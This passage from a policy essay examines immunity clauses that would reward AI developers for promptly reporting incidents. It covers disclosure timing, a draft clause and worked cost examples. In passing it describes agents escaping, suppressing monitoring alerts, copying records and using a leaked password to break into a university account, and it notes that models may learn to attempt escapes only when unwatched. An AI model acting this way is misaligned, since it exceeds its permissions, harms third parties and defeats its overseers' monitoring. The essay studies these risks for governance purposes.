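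The first two dates may be far apart, because developers use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on such monitoring, or on written instructions to the model. Suppose a monitoring system flags an agent's escape on 3 June and the first employee reads the alert on 12 August. The company could truthfully say it discovered the incident in August, but a strict authority might answer that the company had reason to know in June. If a legal deadline is counted only from when a person reads the alert, the company can postpone it by assigning too few people to read alerts.

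The alerts may also be incomplete. OpenAI's agents could suppress them, so the absence of an alert in June would not prove that nothing happened that month. Investigators would need to compare the monitoring records with logs that the agents could not change, such as those of the website they visited.

OpenAI's records cover more than 80 incidents, enough for a proper comparison. An investigator could separate the incidents employees recognised before the letter of 4 August from those they recognised later, and measure how long OpenAI took to notify someone of each. If, for example, employees had recognised 30 incidents before the letter and OpenAI sent notices about 25 of them in the ten days before the subpoena, that would be strong evidence that it had been holding notices back. If the notices instead followed each discovery by about two weeks throughout the summer and autumn, the September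 cluster would be a result of the review.

The comparison would also need to include incidents that OpenAI never disclosed. A company that reported its mild incidents promptly and kept the embarrassing ones secret would look prompt in any list of its disclosures. The state's claim that OpenAI withheld the full set of incidents therefore matters to the question of timing as well as to the lawsuit.

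California may eventually obtain these records. If the case survives OpenAI's objections, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath about when they knew. An early settlement would probably leave most of the dates private, unless California insisted that they be published.

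## Proposals for an immunity clause for AI developers, and objections

Several groups of researchers have recommended protecting AI developers that report their own incidents. None of them could measure how a developer responds to such protection, so they argue from incentives and from other industries. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups overlap. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung each co-wrote two of the papers discussed here, and GovAI, a research organisation where both have worked, published another.

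### What the proposals recommend

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains an early proposal to protect companies from legal liability from taking part in a reporting scheme, modelled on environmental and financial regulation. It raises the concerns that reports would expose developers to lawsuits and that a duty to disclose test results would discourage rigorous testing. In exchange for this protection, it proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests auditors could help detect. Three of the ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the protection.

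Wei and Heim are more cautious. They find a consensus in the safety literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, because a near miss does no harm. For other incidents, they advise legislators to settle in advance what liability a report creates and whether courts can demand the report. They doubt that aviation's voluntary programmes would transfer easily to AI. Labour unions help to run some of those programmes but hardly exist in the AI industry, and if AI developers worked as closely with their regulator as the aviation industry does with its own, they could capture it.

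GovAI recommended in September 2026 that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting". It also recommended reporting duties for near misses and for incidents during training and internal use, independent investigations of serious cases, and rules on which data developers must preserve. A pilot makes sense when there is so little evidence, but a fixed end date would give developers another deadline to plan around. Legislators could instead set a review date and keep the protection for every incident reported before then.

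Brundage and colleagues attach two conditions to the safe harbours they propose for researchers and auditors. The protection would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices, and it should not leave a "liability gap", in which nobody is liable for harm. Legislators could apply the same two conditions to an immunity clause for developers.

The independent investigations that GovAI recommends would need a body to carry them out. US aviation has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, a cybersecurity body modeled on it and created in 2022. The review board had no statutory basis and no power to subpoena evidence, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation. An AI investigator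 without a statute could also be dissolved.

### Objections and replies

Immunity may excuse recklessness. A developer could ignore its engineers' warnings, lose control of an agent, report the next morning and pay nothing. Legislators can exclude reckless developers, but a vague exclusion makes immunity less valuable to everyone else. If a merely careless developer sees a 30% chance that the authority will call it reckless, immunity from a $20 million penalty is worth only $14 million to it. Defining recklessness as ignoring a written warning would be clearer, but managers might then discourage written warnings. A better test would be whether the developer carried out basic safety checks, because it can't pass that test by keeping fewer records.

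Victims have a different complaint, that protected reports hide evidence they need. But companies also hide evidence without immunity. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public, and companies that kept fewer records because they feared lawsuits. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Physicians' stated intentions are weak evidence about what companies would do, though a company's lawyers may have the same worry. A reasonable compromise is to keep the report itself out of court but let courts demand the developer's ordinary records. Victims must also learn of an incident before they can sue over it, and the freight company in the earlier example doesn't know that an agent copied its records.

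Immunity also rewards some developers for reporting what was about to come out anyway. A cut-off reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a developer may learn of a journalist's questions before the authority does. The authority could require each report to list any questions the developer has already received from outsiders. Even a report on a publicised incident can be useful if nobody knows whose agent was responsible, so it may deserve a smaller reduction in penalty.

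The effect of an immunity clause depends partly on the size of the fines it waives. Where the maximum is $1 million, as in California, waiving it will hardly influence a large developer's decision to report, and for the same reason it can hardly make the developer more reckless. Fines in the EU can be much larger, and *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also lists restrictions on distribution, withdrawal of products and publication of enforcement actions among the possible consequences of failing to report. A clause has to leave these powers intact, because an authority can't safely promise to leave a dangerous model on the market. Where fines are small, access to information may be a better incentive. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute reports should receive safety information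 from the others.

The last objection is that reporting duties, audits and whistleblowers make immunity unnecessary. Reporting duties can work. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But many countries have no such duty for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* contains 105 entries on serious incidents, and 78 of them record that no rule exists. Companies also evade existing duties. Some US carmakers told investigators that their cars had no defect, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied.

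Audits have limits too. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme of four assurance levels, auditors can rule out serious deception by a developer only at the highest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would let employees report incidents to the government but wouldn't protect whistleblowers' jobs. Even so, a legislature that can pass only one reform should choose better detection, because immunity works only on developers that expect their incidents to be discovered.

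### A draft clause

The following clause tries to meet these objections. It assumes that the law already requires developers to take certain precautions and to report incidents.

1. **Protection.** The authority waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the reported violation, whatever other evidence turns up. It still collects what the developer saved by breaking the rule. No other authority bound by the law may fine the developer for the same violation.
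2. **Reporting clock.** The developer sends a short first report within seven days of discovery and adds details later. After seven days, the authority waives only 60% of that part of the fine, and two percentage points less for each further full week.
3. **Discovery date.** The clock starts when an employee or contractor first has good reason to suspect the incident, or 14 days after an automated alert, whichever comes first. The report includes the earliest alert, the first staff messages about the incident and any questions from outsiders. A company independent of the developer keeps copies of the logs. A developer that gives a false date loses all protection, and the authority treats the incident as concealed.
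4. **Cut-off.** Protection ends when the authority asks the developer about the incident or serves it with notice of an inspection that would cover it. A general announcement of inspections doesn't count. If an incident is public but its source is unknown, a developer that identifies itself within three days of discovering its role gets half the waiver.
5. **Exclusions.** A developer gets no waiver if it skipped basic safety checks, or if the same fault causes another incident within three years after the developer said it had fixed it.
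6. **Remediation.** The developer stops the agent at once, warns victims within three days of identifying them and submits a repair plan within 30 days. An official who doesn't normally deal with the developer checks the repair.
7. **Victims.** Victims can sue and demand the developer's ordinary records. Each receives a factual summary of what happened to its systems, which it can use in court. The report itself stays out of court. The time limit for suing starts when the victim receives the summary.

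| Term | Delay it prevents | Delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Holding back a report for fear that another authority will use it | Waiting for legislators to offer better terms |
| Reporting clock | Waiting months for a convenient date | Using all seven days |
| Discovery date | Leaving alerts unread, or claiming a recent discovery | Setting up monitoring so that few incidents cause an alert |
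| Cut-off | Reporting only after investigators ask | Reporting late, just before an expected notice, for a smaller waiver |
| Exclusions | Reporting the same fault repeatedly instead of repairing it | Permanent silence by reckless developers |
| Remediation | Leaving the agent running after the report | Dragging out a difficult repair |
| Victims | Telling the authority but not the victim | Staying silent for fear of a lawsuit |

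Recovering the developer's savings also discourages delay, because those savings often grow the longer the violation continues. The authority can estimate what a proper test environment would have cost, but it will find it harder to value a lead over a competitor.

The discovery rule can't rely on automated alerts alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring systems, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The draft counts incidents by cause. If agents escape 30 times through one badly configured server before the developer's first report, the developer can get the waiver for all 30 escapes. It loses the waiver if agents escape through the same server after the supposed repair.

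Unlike the EPA's policy, the draft doesn't exclude incidents that caused serious harm, because the exclusion for skipped checks already covers the worst conduct.

The official who checks the repair can't rely only on the number of new reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that training a model not to attempt escapes can accidentally teach it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall whether the training worked or failed in this way. Tests that the model can't recognise as tests would help the official determine which had happened.

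*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests limiting how much a report reveals by setting different levels of detail for publication, reproducing the incident and court cases. The public version could use broad categories instead of a narrative. Doing so protects trade secrets but may not hide which developer was involved.

### A discovery ten weeks before inspections

Suppose a developer discovers on 21 January that an agent under test used a leaked password to enter a university's cloud account. The authority has already announced that it will inspect every developer's test environments on 1 April, ten weeks later. The developer did the basic checks but missed a badly configured server, so it broke the law without being reckless.

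The authority would fine the developer $20 million for the seriousness of the violation and collect the $1 million it saved. If the authority finds the incident itself, it adds $20 million for concealment. Lawsuits and publicity cost the developer $3 million however the incident comes out. Until 1 April, each week of silence is worth $500,000 to the developer, because its engineers can finish a product instead of repairing the test environment. The authority can't recover that gain because it can't measure it. Each week before 1 April, there is a 1% chance that the incident comes out. If it hasn't come out by then, there is a 40% chance that the inspectors find it.

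The table shows the developer's expected cost minus its gain from silence. The middle column assumes a simpler clause that has the same waiver and uses an inspection notice as the cut-off, but has no reporting clock.

| What the developer does | No clause | Waiver without a clock | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at once | $24.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Reports on day 7 | $23.7 million | $3.9 million | $3.9 million |
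| Reports on 31 March and gives the true date | $21.1 million | $3.0 million | $13.2 million |
| Never reports | $15.3 million | $15.3 million | $15.3 million |

Without a clause, the developer stays silent and risks the inspectors finding the incident. Under the simple waiver, it reports, but only on the eve of the inspections, when an intruder's password has been working at the university for almost ten weeks. Under the draft clause, the developer's best option is to report on day 7. If it misses that deadline, it is still better off making an honest late report than staying silent, and because the waiver shrinks over time, it has a reason to report before 31 March.

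The developer could also report on 31 March and claim that it had just discovered the incident. If nobody found out, this would cost it about $3 million, slightly less than reporting on day 7. If the lie were discovered, it would lose the waiver and pay the $20 million for concealment. Lying is therefore cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below about 2.4%. Several engineers know about the incident, and another company holds copies of the logs, so the chance is probably higher than that. The chance would be much lower if a single engineer had noticed the intrusion and no monitoring system had recorded it.

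Even with the full waiver, the developer does better to stay silent if lawsuits and publicity cost more than about $24 million, instead of the assumed $3 million, or if the inspectors have less than about an 11% chance of finding the incident. A legislator who copied the clause but gave the authority too few inspectors would probably get few reports from developers in this position.

### Whether to announce inspections

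An authority should make sure developers know that inspections are coming, even if it doesn't say when. The announced date causes the delay in the middle column, but the developer reports only because it expects inspections. If it expected none, it would gain slightly more from ten weeks of silence than it would lose from the risk of exposure.

Notice also gives honest developers time to search old logs, ask the authority what an unclear definition covers and free engineers to answer questions. Suppose six developers each have an unnoticed incident in their logs, and inspectors have a 40% chance of finding each one. Surprise inspections would uncover 2.4 of the incidents on average. If notice led four of the developers to search their logs and report what they found, the authority would learn of 4.8 on average, including those that inspectors found at the other two.

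However, a dishonest developer can use the same weeks to delete logs or tidy up its test environments. An authority can limit this by separating the developer's search from the inspection. For example, it could announce in January that it will inspect test environments during the year, order developers to preserve their logs from that day, and give them until the end of March to search those logs. After that, its inspectors would arrive without notice. Incidents that a developer discovers during the search would qualify for the full waiver if it reports them within seven days.

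Some developers would still claim to have discovered old incidents in the last week of March. The preserved alerts would expose some of these claims, because the draft clause starts the reporting clock no later than 14 days after an alert. The dates on which new laws and penalties take effect cannot be kept secret, so the reporting clock has to deal with delays before those dates.
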